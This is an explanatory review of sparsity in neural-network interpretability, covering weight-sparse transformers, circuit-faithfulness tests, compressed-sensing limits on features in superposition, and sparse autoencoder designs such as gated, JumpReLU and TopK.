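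The stretching makes exact zeros possible. The probability that a gate is not zero is σ(ln α + β ln 11), which is 77% when α is 1 and 14% when α is 0.05. The sum of these probabilities is the expected number of non-zero weights. The penalty is λ times this sum, so it varies smoothly with α. After training, a fixed value replaces the random draw, and this value is exactly zero when α is below 1/11. The penalty does not shrink the weights, because it depends on α and not on their size.

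Researchers still use these "hard-concrete" gates. Bagrow and Bongard apply them to small networks for scientific modelling in *Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (2026), but note earlier complaints that the gates' randomness causes problems in large networks and that their settings are hard to tune.

### Keeping only the largest weights

A blunter method takes an ordinary gradient step and then sets all but the largest weights to zero. This is iterative hard thresholding applied to a network. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, used it at OpenAI to train language models for readability. Their recipe has three main parts:

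1. Update every weight, including those now at zero, with AdamW, a standard version of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight.
2. In each weight matrix, keep the entries with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero. Every matrix keeps the same fraction.
3. Start with all weights non-zero and lower the fraction steadily over the first half of training.

A weight at zero can become non-zero again if one update makes it larger than the smallest weight kept. In the property-tax example, hard thresholding got stuck because the missing variable's weight was always too small after an update to be kept. The gradual schedule makes this less likely by giving weights time to grow before only a few are kept, and Gao and colleagues found that it helped substantially. They also kept at least four non-zero weights per neuron so that fewer neurons would permanently stop activating.

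They also tried hard-concrete gates on a small language task. The loss was slightly higher at every level of sparsity, and under a strong penalty the gates often all closed, which stopped the learning.

### Weight-sparse transformers

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. For each token, it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, whose entries are called channels. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and layers of neurons (MLP layers) process each token separately. In an ordinary, dense transformer, every neuron reads from and writes to every channel. Gao and colleagues wanted each neuron to connect to only a few channels.

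Most of their models had eight layers and 2,048 channels, and were trained on Python code. In the sparsest, about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero. The researchers also imposed mild activation sparsity, so that about a quarter of the units were active at a time.

To measure readability, they wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations of a piece of code. One asks whether a string that opened with a single or double quotation mark should close with the same kind. Another asks whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit that could do the job. A circuit consists of nodes, such as neurons and individual reads from or writes to a channel, and edges, which are the non-zero weights between them. The search worked like this:

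1. Give every node an adjustable number, and keep the node only if its number is positive.
2. Replace the activation of every deleted node with its average over the training data, so that it no longer carries information about the input.
3. Minimise the task loss plus a penalty on the number of nodes kept. An on-off rule has no useful slope, so the gradient calculation uses the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve in its place.
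4. Adjust the number of nodes until the task loss reaches 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the correct token.

Circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same loss on ordinary text prediction. When Gao and colleagues deleted a circuit and left the rest of the network alone, performance collapsed, so those nodes were necessary for the task. Reducing the number of non-zero weights in a model of fixed size gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening the model while holding the number of non-zero weights constant gave smaller circuits and better predictions.

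Their main measure of circuit size is the number of edges, which somewhat favours sparse models. A dense circuit has an edge wherever one of its nodes can read from another, so it usually has more edges than a sparse circuit with the same number of nodes.

### Reading the circuits

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in an early MLP layer responds to both kinds of opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string, where its sign determines which mark the model predicts. The parts of this circuit have 41 edges to the whole network, and the task uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues therefore hope that a person could have found the circuit without already knowing the task.

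For nested lists, one attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens, which gives a rough measure of depth. A second head compares this measure with a threshold, and the model predicts two closing brackets if the measure is higher. Because the measure is an average, it falls in long lists, where brackets make up a smaller share of the text. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the full model would fail on long nested lists. It did, as did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting an unknown mistake is much stronger evidence for the explanation than a plausible diagram.

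These are favourable cases because the team chose three circuits that looked simple. They spent about a day on each. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the team doubted that anyone could trace the circuit without data from the task. In harder tasks, concepts were often still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

### Do the circuits describe the model?

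*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories, measuring circuits by nodes instead of edges. Sparse models still had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, so the advantage is not just an effect of counting edges. On the third task, only some of the sparse models had smaller circuits.

But the search could also find circuits that the model did not use. In one task, the model has to follow a name with "he" or "she". Drori changed the correct answers to the nonsensical "is" for male names and "when" for female names. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave these answers with more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task. When there are thousands of nodes to choose from, the search can create a new behaviour by deleting some of them, as well as isolate one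 the model already has.

Another test used sentences with two people, where the last word should be "him" or "her" to match the first person. Drori ran the search 100 times on sentences in which the two had opposite genders, and 77 runs reached the target loss. A circuit can pass this test by using the first name, or by using the second and choosing the opposite gender. Many of the 77 circuits used the second name, and failed completely when both people had the same gender. The full model gave the correct word an average probability of 81% in those cases, so it must have been using a different method.

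Drori deleted nodes by setting them to zero instead of to their average because this gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that averages might have been more faithful. The criticism concerns the search for circuits and does not settle whether sparse training makes the model itself easier to understand.

### Testing one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, approached that question without searching for circuits. They took one non-zero weight from an MLP layer, left the rest of the model intact, and asked whether a short description could predict when the weight matters. The test has four steps:

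1. Set the weight to zero and record where in a body of text the model's predictions change most.
2. Show those passages to a language model and ask it for short Python rules that pick them out, such as "the current token is *import* or *from*". Collect about 100 candidate rules.
3. For each rule, switch the weight on only where the rule holds, and then only where it does not hold, and measure the loss each time.
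4. Choose the best rule and test it again on new text.

Let L₁ be the loss with the weight in place, L₀ the loss without it, and L_R the loss when the weight is on only where the rule holds. The recovery is

(L₀ − L_R)/(L₀ − L₁).

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3404, and restoring it only where the rule holds lowers the loss to 2.34004. Restoring the weight there recovers 90% of the increase. For a good rule, this figure must be at least 75%, and restoring the weight only where the rule doesn't hold must recover no more than 25%. The rule may hold at no more than half of all positions, which excludes rules that are nearly always true.

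A weight counts as robustly interpretable if its average score over ten further samples of text passes the test and clearly exceeds what noise could produce. The results, as percentages of the non-zero weights sampled, were:

| Model | Same text | New text | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori, dense | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
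| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

Drori's two models provide the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. The sparse model's robust rate is about six times the dense model's. Pythia-70m, a small general-purpose language model, differs from the Python model in much more than sparsity.

The rate rises to roughly a quarter among the sparse-model weights whose removal does the most harm. In the Python model, one neuron that responds to numbers has nine non-zero input weights with separate roles. Some respond to one-digit numbers and others to two-digit or three-digit ones, so "detects numbers" is an incomplete description of the neuron.

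Even in the best model, 85% of the non-zero weights failed the robust test. Some may have roles that the rules could not express, since nearly all the rules depended on only two or three neighbouring tokens. The choice of language model used to write the rules also shifted the rates by up to 30 percentage points, although the four models always ranked in the same order. A passing rule shows when a weight matters, but not what the weight contributes to the calculation.

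### The cost, and ways around it

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Graphics processors get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, which scattered zeros break up. On one common chip, the circuits for multiplying blocks perform about 989 trillion operations a second, while the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion. Training also requires computing updates for all the zero weights, in case one should become non-zero again. Gao and colleagues think it unlikely that sparse models will ever match the most capable dense ones.

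They therefore tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They took a dense model that was already trained, then trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate the activations of one model into those of the other before each attention and MLP layer. The training penalises translation errors and changes in the prediction when the calculation starts in one model and finishes in the other. In a test with a four-layer dense model, they took the channel in the sparse model that records the type of quotation mark, switched it from double to single, and passed the change across the bridge. The dense model then became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar change to a channel that predicts a colon at the end of a line had a weaker effect. These two examples are early evidence from a small model, and they don't show that the sparse model explains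 everything the dense one does.

An approach that takes less compute leaves the weights dense and makes only the attention sparse. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) started from existing pretrained models. They added a random gate to every link through which one token can attend to another, and minimised the expected number of open gates while requiring the loss to stay close to a target. This expected number is the sum of the gates' probabilities of being open, which is also the L1 norm of those probabilities. The same relation between L1 and an average count makes L1 the convex envelope of L0.

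| Model | Loss before | Target loss | Links still active |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo, 7 billion parameters | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

The final losses were within 0.01 of the targets. GPT-2 read passages of 64 tokens, so 0.22% comes to fewer than ten links per attention head. Draye and colleagues also looked for the smallest set of parts that accounts for 90% of a model's preference for the right answer on a task. The sparse models needed up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer connections between parts. However, the gates open and close depending on the input, so this is a form of activation sparsity. The open gates show which tokens exchange information, but each head and MLP layer still uses dense weights.

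Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of an ordinary language model's calculation as the units that sparse autoencoders extract from the model. If that holds widely, researchers could trace some circuits in existing dense-weight models without retraining them.

Gao and colleagues demonstrated weight-sparse training only in small models, and they say that keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights remains a challenge.

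## What compressed sensing says about features in superposition

The most capable language models have dense weights, so a researcher who wants to read one has to look for sparsity in its activations instead. Individual neurons are a poor place to start, because in language models they seldom match one recognisable feature each. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, suggest a reason. A network may give each feature a direction in its activations, and those directions need not line up with single neurons. If feature j has the value xⱼ and the direction aⱼ, the activations are

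y = x₁a₁ + x₂a₂ + … + xₙaₙ = Ax.

This is the equation of compressed sensing. The layer has m dimensions, the columns of A are the n feature directions, and x lists how strongly each feature is present. If n is larger than m, the directions cannot all be orthogonal, and the features are in superposition. The vector x is probably very sparse, since a given text involves few of the things a model has learned about. For example, Elhage and colleagues note that language models have learned about several of them, although they presumably come up less than once in a million tokens.

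The equation predicts that activations are additive. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) gave an image network pictures of an elephant, a pink ball, and both together. The sum of the activations for the first two pictures resembled the activations for the third. The same happened with photographs of a dog, a cat, and both together. Ten further examples gave a statistically significant result, although that is a small sample of what a network can represent.

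Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* that, if the equation holds, the features are guaranteed to be recoverable when x is sparse and A has the restricted isometry property. In a network, training determines A, so A may not have this property.

A neuron can respond to several features even when they are not in superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give the example of two features stored along the axes of a plane, one per neuron. Rotating both directions by 45° makes each neuron respond to both features, but the directions stay orthogonal, so the features do not interfere.

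### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues tested whether training produces superposition by using artificial data whose features they knew. Each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezed the n features into m numbers, y = Ax, and then tried to rebuild them as

x̂ = ReLU(AᵀAx + b).

Training adjusted A (W in the paper) and the bias b to reduce the squared error, with more weight on some features than on others.

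Without the ReLU, the network stored only the m most important features, because storing another would have added more error through interference than it removed. The network with the ReLU did the same when features were often active, but as they became rarer, it stored additional features in overlapping directions.

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate the idea with three colours in two dimensions. Red has the direction (1, 0), green (−½, √3/2) and blue (−½, −√3/2). The directions are 120° apart, so each pair has an inner product of −½. The table shows what the toy model's read-out gives with no bias:

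| Red, green, blue | AᵀAx | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, −½, −½) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (½, ½, −1) | (½, ½, 0) |
| (1, 0.4, 0) | (0.8, −0.1, −0.7) | (0.8, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When only one colour is present, all the interference is negative and the ReLU removes it. When red and green are equally strong, the read-out finds the right colours but halves their strengths. If green is faint and red is strong, it misses the green.

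The ReLU alone cannot remove positive interference, so the network also uses a bias. Suppose five colours are spaced evenly around the plane, as in the regular pentagon that Elhage and colleagues' network learned for five features in two dimensions. If one colour is present at strength 1, each read-out is the inner product with that colour's direction: 1 for the colour itself, 0.31 for its two neighbours, which are 72° away, and −0.81 for the other two. A bias of −0.31 brings the neighbours down to zero. It also lowers the read-out of the colour that is present to 0.69, which the network can offset by making its feature vectors longer, and it erases any colour fainter than 0.31.

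If every bias is −λ, the toy model's read-out ReLU(Aᵀy − λ) performs soft thresholding for entries that cannot be negative. It is the same as the first round of ISTA under that constraint, started from zero with a step size of 1. ISTA would then run further rounds, which the toy model does not.

L1 minimisation can recover the faint green that this read-out misses. The null space of the three-colour matrix consists of the multiples of (1, 1, 1), so every solution for the mixture (1, 0.4, 0) has the form (1 + t, 0.4 + t, t). If colour amounts cannot be negative, t must be at least zero, and the L1 norm is smallest at t = 0, which gives the true mixture. Without that restriction, L1 minimisation would give (0.6, 0, −0.4) instead.

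No decoder can distinguish all three colours at equal strength from no colour at all, because both give the same activations. Likewise, a dark red of (⅓, 0, 0) and a salmon of (1, ⅔, ⅔) give identical activations. Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that the representation is unique if at most two colours are present.

### Linear read-outs and other decoders

The number of features a layer can hold depends on the decoder, the procedure that recovers x from y. A researcher can run basis pursuit, which needs only about k log(n/k) dimensions to recover k active features out of n if A is suitable. But a neuron in the network's next layer can only take a weighted sum of the activations and apply a simple function to it.

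Shi and colleagues show how much the choice of decoder can matter, using an example where two features are stored in a single number, y = x₁ − x₂. Each feature is either 0 or 1. Decoding x₁ as ReLU(y) and x₂ as ReLU(−y) is correct unless both features are active. If each is active 1% of the time, independently of the other, this decoder accounts for about 99% of the variance of each feature. The best linear decoder accounts for 50%, however rare the features are. Poor performance on a linear test is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks a feature.

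Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, ask what a linear decoder needs if it has to work for every pattern of k active features. For each feature i there must be a probe, a vector pᵢ, such that

|pᵢᵀAx − xᵢ| < ε

for every k-sparse x with entries between −1 and 1. They proved that, for a fixed ε, a number of dimensions of order k² log n is enough and that at least the order of (k²/log k) log(n/k) is necessary. Apart from logarithmic factors, linear decoding therefore needs about k² dimensions, while L1 minimisation needs about k.

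The first bound comes from using each feature's own direction as its probe. If every pair of directions has an inner product below ε/k in absolute value, k active features together disturb a read-out by less than ε. Directions with random entries of ±1/√m have this property once m is of order k² log n/ε².

The second bound has to cover every choice of probes. Its proof considers the table of inner products pᵢᵀaⱼ, which measure how strongly probe i responds to feature j:

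1. Each probe must respond to its own feature with a value close to 1, so the diagonal of the table is close to 1. Because the activations have only m dimensions, the table has rank at most m.
2. A theorem by Alon shows that such a table must have a sizeable entry off the diagonal if its rank is low. This applies to any large enough group of features, so every such group contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k.
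3. Interfering pairs must then be so common that some probe responds this strongly to at least 2k other features.
4. At least k of those responses have the same sign. Activating those k features together pushes the probe's error above ε.

Feature directions can overlap substantially. Even if the directions for "cat" and "happy" were close together, a linear decoder could separate the two features perfectly, using a "cat" probe perpendicular to the "happy" direction and a "happy" probe perpendicular to the "cat" direction.

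Garg and colleagues also proved that adding a bias and an increasing activation function does not lower the order of the requirement for yes-or-no features, because an increasing function cannot correct two wrongly ranked weighted sums. This is compatible with the 99% in Shi and colleagues' example, which is an average over inputs that seldom activate both features, whereas the theorem requires the decoder to work on every pattern, including the rare bad ones.

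### Every pattern or most patterns

The bad patterns cause large errors because the effects of the active features add up instead of partly cancelling. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions and a million random feature directions of length 1, two directions typically have an inner product of about ±1/√4096, or ±0.016. If 25 features are active at strength 1, their combined effect on another feature's read-out is typically about √25 × 0.016, or 0.08. But the 25 features whose directions overlap most with a given one have inner products of about 0.067 each, all positive. Activating those 25 raises the read-out by about 1.7, so an absent feature can have a higher read-out than the 1 that an active feature would produce on its own.

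Interference generally grows in proportion to k if the overlaps all have the same sign, and to √k if their signs are random. Ignoring logarithmic factors, keeping it small takes a number of dimensions proportional to k² in the first case and to k in the second.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues work out both cases for the toy model's read-out, with features that are either 0 or 1. They count recovery as a success if ReLU(AᵀAx + b) is non-zero for exactly the active features. Their cleanest result is for equiangular tight frames, matrices whose columns have length 1, cover all directions evenly and overlap equally in absolute value. One such frame has 50 directions in 25 dimensions, and the inner product of any two different directions is 1/7 or −1/7. With k features active, the read-out can be as high as k/7 for an absent feature and as low as 1 − (k − 1)/7 for an active one. A single threshold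 separates active from absent features for every pattern only if k is at most 3. But Ivanitskiy and colleagues show a pattern with six active features that the read-out recovers.

For any equiangular tight frame with coherence μ and more than m + 1 columns, the same reasoning limits k to less than (1 + 1/μ)/2, or about √m/2 when n is much larger than m. This is the same bound as the coherence guarantee for basis pursuit. Basis pursuit often succeeds beyond it, but Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved that it is the true limit for the toy model's read-out on these frames.

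In the random-pattern case, each feature is active independently with the same probability. The read-out then finds the right features with high probability if the columns cover all directions evenly, their coherence is well below 1/log n, and the average number of active features is a small enough multiple of m/log n.

Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, obtains a similar count by making the directions random instead of the pattern. The theorem fixes any set of k features and then draws all n directions independently and uniformly. Without noise, every linear read-out aᵢᵀy is within ε of xᵢ with probability at least 1 − δ if

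m ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ).

This is of order k log n. The probability is over draws of the directions, so when δ is small, most random matrices handle most patterns, provided the patterns do not depend on the matrix. With δ at 1%, for example, at least 90% of matrices fail on fewer than 10% of the patterns. The theorem does not guarantee that a particular network can handle every pattern.

### A million features in 4,096 dimensions

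The table evaluates these formulas at m = 4,096 and n = 1,000,000. The third column omits all constants, so it gives only a rough order of magnitude. The last column uses the constants from the proofs, with a 1% chance of failure where the theorem involves one. The linear decoders may have an error of up to ½, which is small enough to tell a feature at 0 from one at 1.

| Decoder and patterns | Formula | Active features, constants omitted | Active features, proved constants |
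|---|---|---|---|
| L1, every pattern | m = k ln(n/k) | 545 | 29 |
| L1, one given pattern | m = k ln(n/k) | 545 | about 200 |
| Linear, every pattern | m = k² ln n | 17 | 4 |
| Toy model, every pattern, equiangular tight frame | k = √m | 64 | 32 |
| Toy model, random patterns | k = m/ln n | 296 | at most 16 |
| Linear, one given pattern, random directions | m = k ln n | 296 | 26 |

The L1 constants come from the bounds for Gaussian matrices by Rudelson and Vershynin and by Chandrasekaran, Recht and colleagues. For linear decoding of every pattern, the formula for the necessary condition gives 38 instead of 17.

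Two of the entries are more optimistic than they look. No equiangular tight frame of exactly this size exists, because 1/μ would have to be an odd whole number and it is 64.13. The figure of 16 for random patterns assumes the lowest coherence that the Welch bound allows, about 0.016. A million random directions would have a coherence of about 0.11, but the theorem gives no guarantee for coherence above about 0.04.

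The two rows for one given pattern are the most directly comparable, because both assume random directions and a 99% chance of success. In these rows, L1 minimisation is guaranteed to handle about eight times as many active features as the linear read-out. A network might use some of that extra capacity. Vompa points out that transformers can implement iterative recovery algorithms over several layers, so a model could in principle pack features too densely for any single read-out to separate.

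Garg and colleagues conclude that a layer can store exponentially many features, but this holds only if k, the number of features active at once, stays fixed as the total number n grows. Elhage and colleagues instead assume that each feature is active with a fixed probability, so k grows in proportion to n. If each feature is active on one token in 10,000, a million features give k = 100. The number of dimensions needed, k ln(n/k) with constants omitted, then reaches 4,096 at about 4.4 million features, and doubling the number of features would double the dimensions needed.

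### Assumptions about real networks

None of these theorems gives the value of k, the number of active features, in a real model. That number depends on what counts as a feature, and Elhage and colleagues consider three possible definitions without committing to any.

The theorems also assume that each feature has a single direction and adds to the activations in proportion to its strength. Shi and colleagues cite studies finding that language models represent some quantities along curves and that some concepts need several dimensions. It is not known how common these cases are. A feature that follows a curve does not fit y = Ax with one column per feature, so the counts in the table do not apply to it.

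The results for typical patterns also require some form of randomness, but real features are related to one another. Vompa notes that features which often occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December", can have similar directions. This interference helps on most text, because each feature makes the other easier to detect when both are present. But in an unusual combination such as "Christmas in July", the read-out for "December" may respond even though the feature is absent. Testing a decoder on ordinary text could miss such failures.

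Storing a feature is also easier than computing one. Shi and colleagues report a result by Adler and Shavit about networks that must be able to compute any chosen list of conditions of the form "feature i and feature j are both active". With a fixed number of layers and fixed precision, a network of width m can compute at most on the order of m²/log m such conditions, whereas a layer of that width can store exponentially many sparse features. For a width of 4,096, the limit is about two million, ignoring constant factors.

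Compressed sensing assumes that the decoder knows A, and this is the hardest assumption to meet. Researchers can read the feature directions off the weights in the toy model, but in a language model they see only y and have to infer both the directions and the features. The directions affect even simple comparisons between networks. Liu and colleagues calculated that if two networks store the same features in unrelated random directions, standard similarity measures give them a score of about m/n, which is about 0.4% for 4,096 dimensions and a million features.

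More than one dictionary may reproduce a network's activations equally well, so finding one that does would not prove that its columns are the network's own features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) investigates when the dictionary is unique, assuming a well-behaved matrix and sparse, non-negative features. The paper explains its main theorem by analogy with a vocabulary for describing situations. Any vocabulary with one word fewer that still describes every situation perfectly needs twice as many words to describe at least one of them. A sudden rise in the number of active features as the dictionary shrinks would therefore be a sign of the right size. But the analogy requires perfect descriptions, and a dictionary learned from a real network's activations will usually fit them only approximately.

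## Sparse autoencoders and the move away from L1

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns the dictionary A and the codes x from a language model's activation vectors y by rebuilding each vector from a few active units out of many. Early SAEs for language models used an L1 penalty to keep the number of active units low. Most researchers have since replaced it with methods that control that number more directly.

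### The original design

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a transformer with a single MLP layer of 512 neurons. One of the neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. To find cleaner units, they recorded 8 billion activation vectors and trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 hidden units, or latents. Training repeats four steps:

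1. Subtract a learned constant vector b from the activation vector y.
2. Compute the code x = ReLU(W(y − b) + c), where W is a matrix with one row for each latent and c is a list of biases. This part of the network is the encoder.
3. Rebuild the activations as ŷ = Ax + b. This part is the decoder, and each column of A is the direction of one latent.
4. Compute the loss ‖y − ŷ‖₂² + λ‖x‖₁, and adjust W, A, b and c by gradient descent to reduce it.

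As in other networks, rescaling could lower the L1 penalty without making x any sparser. If a column became 100 times longer and its latent 100 times smaller, the penalty would fall but ŷ would stay the same. Bricken's team therefore fixed the length of every column at 1. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes a later alternative that lets the lengths vary and multiplies each latent in the penalty by the length of its column, a product that rescaling doesn't change.

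Some latents stop activating during training. ReLU is flat for negative inputs, so a latent whose pre-activation is negative on every example receives no gradient and stays "dead". Bricken and colleagues periodically reset such latents to match activation vectors that the SAE was reconstructing poorly.

### One pass instead of a solver

An SAE has to learn the matrix A, which compressed sensing takes as known, and it computes the codes in a single pass through the encoder instead of running a solver. Classical dictionary learning also learns A, but it alternates between solving for the codes with A fixed and updating A with the codes fixed. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) shows that the SAE encoder has the form of the first iteration of a solver such as ISTA, started from zero, with a learned matrix W in place of Aᵀ.

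Bricken and colleagues tried several iterative methods but preferred the SAE encoder's single pass, partly because it scales easily to billions of activation vectors. They also worried that a stronger method might recover features that the language model cannot access, whereas an SAE encoder is about as powerful as one of the model's own MLP layers.

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that such a single-pass encoder can't recover every sparse code, even when compressed sensing guarantees that a solver could. To see why, suppose features take various positive strengths, and the encoder must return the exact code whenever at most two of the n features are active. Before the ReLU, the encoder computes WAx plus a constant.

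1. When only feature i is active, output i must equal its strength, whatever the strength is. The i-th diagonal entry of WA must therefore be 1, and the constant must be 0.
2. When feature j becomes active too, output i must not change. The entry of WA in row i and column j must therefore be 0.
3. This applies to every pair, so WA must be the n × n identity matrix, which has rank n. But the activations have only m dimensions, so WA has rank at most m, which is less than n.

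The ReLU doesn't help, because it leaves positive values unchanged. The theorem requires exact recovery of every sparse code, though, and O'Neill and colleagues accept that a single pass can still find the right features with high probability when the codes are random. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, a 2026 paper, points out that the gap closes only if the encoder is well trained as well as expressive enough.

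In tests with 16 artificial features in eight dimensions, with three features active at a time, an iterative solver produced codes that matched the true ones more than 10% better than the SAE's did. O'Neill and colleagues then trained three kinds of encoder on activations from GPT-2, each with 16,896 latents. To score readability, they had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o explain 500 latents per method. A second copy of GPT-4o used each explanation to predict which new examples would activate the latent.

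| Encoder | Reconstruction error | L0 | Dead latents | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass (SAE) | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Iterative solver, 100 steps | 0.070 | about 18.6 | 0% | about 0.6 |

The hidden layer made the latents much easier to explain, which is evidence against the worry that stronger encoders find unnatural features. But the iterative solver, the closest of the three to compressed sensing, did no better than the SAE. O'Neill's team suspects it tuned the solver badly. Until someone repeats the test with a well-tuned solver, it will remain unclear whether more accurate sparse codes are also easier to explain.

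### Shrinkage in a single latent

An SAE trained with L1 also makes its active latents too weak. Suppose only one latent is active, its column has length 1, and the value that would rebuild the activations exactly is z. The loss for a positive latent value x is

(z − x)² + λx.

For a latent x ≥ 0 that should be z, the loss is (z − x)² + λx. Its slope is −2(z − x) + λ, which is zero at x = z − λ/2. With λ = 0.5, a latent that should be 2 becomes 1.75. This raises the squared error from 0 to 0.0625 but lowers the penalty from 1 to 0.875, so the total falls. A latent that should be 0.25 or less becomes zero. This is soft thresholding with a threshold of λ/2 rather than λ, because the squared error here lacks the factor of ½ used earlier. The decoder can't compensate with longer columns because their length is fixed.

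In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) measured the effect by freezing the decoder and the choice of active latents, then adjusting the values of those latents to minimise the squared error. In L1-trained SAEs the values tended to rise, as the formula predicts. This refitting improved the reconstruction but closed only part of the gap to an SAE trained without L1. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, gives a likely reason. The penalty acts throughout training, so it can also lead the SAE to learn worse directions, which rescaling the latents afterwards doesn't correct.

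### Separating choice from size

Interference between features makes the problem worse. As in the toy model, a negative bias removes false signals but also weakens true ones, because the same number determines both whether a latent is active and how large its activation is. Three newer designs determine the two separately.

A gated SAE computes each latent's value along two paths. One path produces a gate of 0 or 1, the other produces a size, and the value is their product. The gate has no useful gradient, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues apply the L1 penalty to the positive part of the number that determines it. They also add a second reconstruction loss, which measures how well a frozen copy of the decoder rebuilds y from these positive parts. L1 still encourages sparsity, but it no longer shrinks the sizes that the main decoder uses. The two paths share their weights apart from a scale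 factor for each latent, so the second path adds few parameters.

A JumpReLU SAE gives each latent i its own threshold θᵢ. Pre-activations above the threshold pass through unchanged, and the rest become zero. The loss is the squared error plus λ times L0. For a single input, a tiny change in a threshold usually leaves the loss unchanged, so the slope of the loss with respect to the threshold is zero. But the average loss over many inputs varies smoothly, because raising the threshold slightly switches the latent off only on the few inputs where its pre-activation was just above the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate the slope of this average from the inputs whose pre-activations fall within a narrow window around the threshold. For one latent considered alone, switching off a value of θ adds θ² to the squared error and reduces the penalty by λ, so the best threshold is √λ.

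A TopK SAE keeps the k largest latents for each input and sets the others to zero. It needs no sparsity penalty, and the researcher sets the L0 directly instead of searching for a λ that produces it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that using the same k for every token is probably not ideal. BatchTopK instead keeps the largest values across a batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more latents than others.

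The table shows each rule applied to two inputs with three latents. The ReLU has a bias of −1, JumpReLU has a threshold of 1, and the last two methods keep an average of two latents per input.

| Method | Input (3, 1.2, 0.9) | Input (1.1, 0.3, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (2, 0.2, 0) | (0.1, 0, 0) |
| JumpReLU | (3, 1.2, 0) | (1.1, 0, 0) |
| TopK | (3, 1.2, 0) | (1.1, 0.3, 0) |
| BatchTopK | (3, 1.2, 0.9) | (1.1, 0, 0) |

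Zhu and colleagues proved that each of these rules is the first step of a solver for a different version of sparse recovery. ReLU with a negative bias corresponds to an L1 penalty, JumpReLU to an L0 penalty, and TopK to a limit of k on L0. All three versions require the code to be non-negative. Zhu's team argues against that restriction and proposes keeping the k entries with the largest absolute values, so that one latent could be positive for "man" and negative for "woman".

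None of these designs removes the encoder gap. They all leave the values they keep unchanged, so the rank argument applies to them too.

### How the designs compared, and which ones survive

The new designs outperformed plain L1 in all the first comparisons. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents as L1-trained ones for similar reconstruction quality. Gated SAEs took up to 50% more computation per training step, so they gave the L1-trained SAEs dictionaries 50% larger to make the comparison fair. Twelve raters, all authors or colleagues, also judged whether individual latents were interpretable. Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average on a scale from 0 to 2, but the difference was not statistically significant.

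Gao and colleagues found that TopK gave the best trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction among the designs they tested, and that its lead over L1 grew with the number of latents. They trained a TopK SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted only about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute, so even this very large SAE lost information that GPT-4 uses to make predictions.

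Rajamanoharan and colleagues then tested JumpReLU on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed the activations better than gated SAEs at every level of sparsity, and at least as well as TopK SAEs. Raters found randomly chosen latents from the three designs similarly interpretable. JumpReLU and TopK produced more latents than gated SAEs that were active on over 10% of tokens. These latents tended to be harder to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06% of a dictionary of 131,000 latents.

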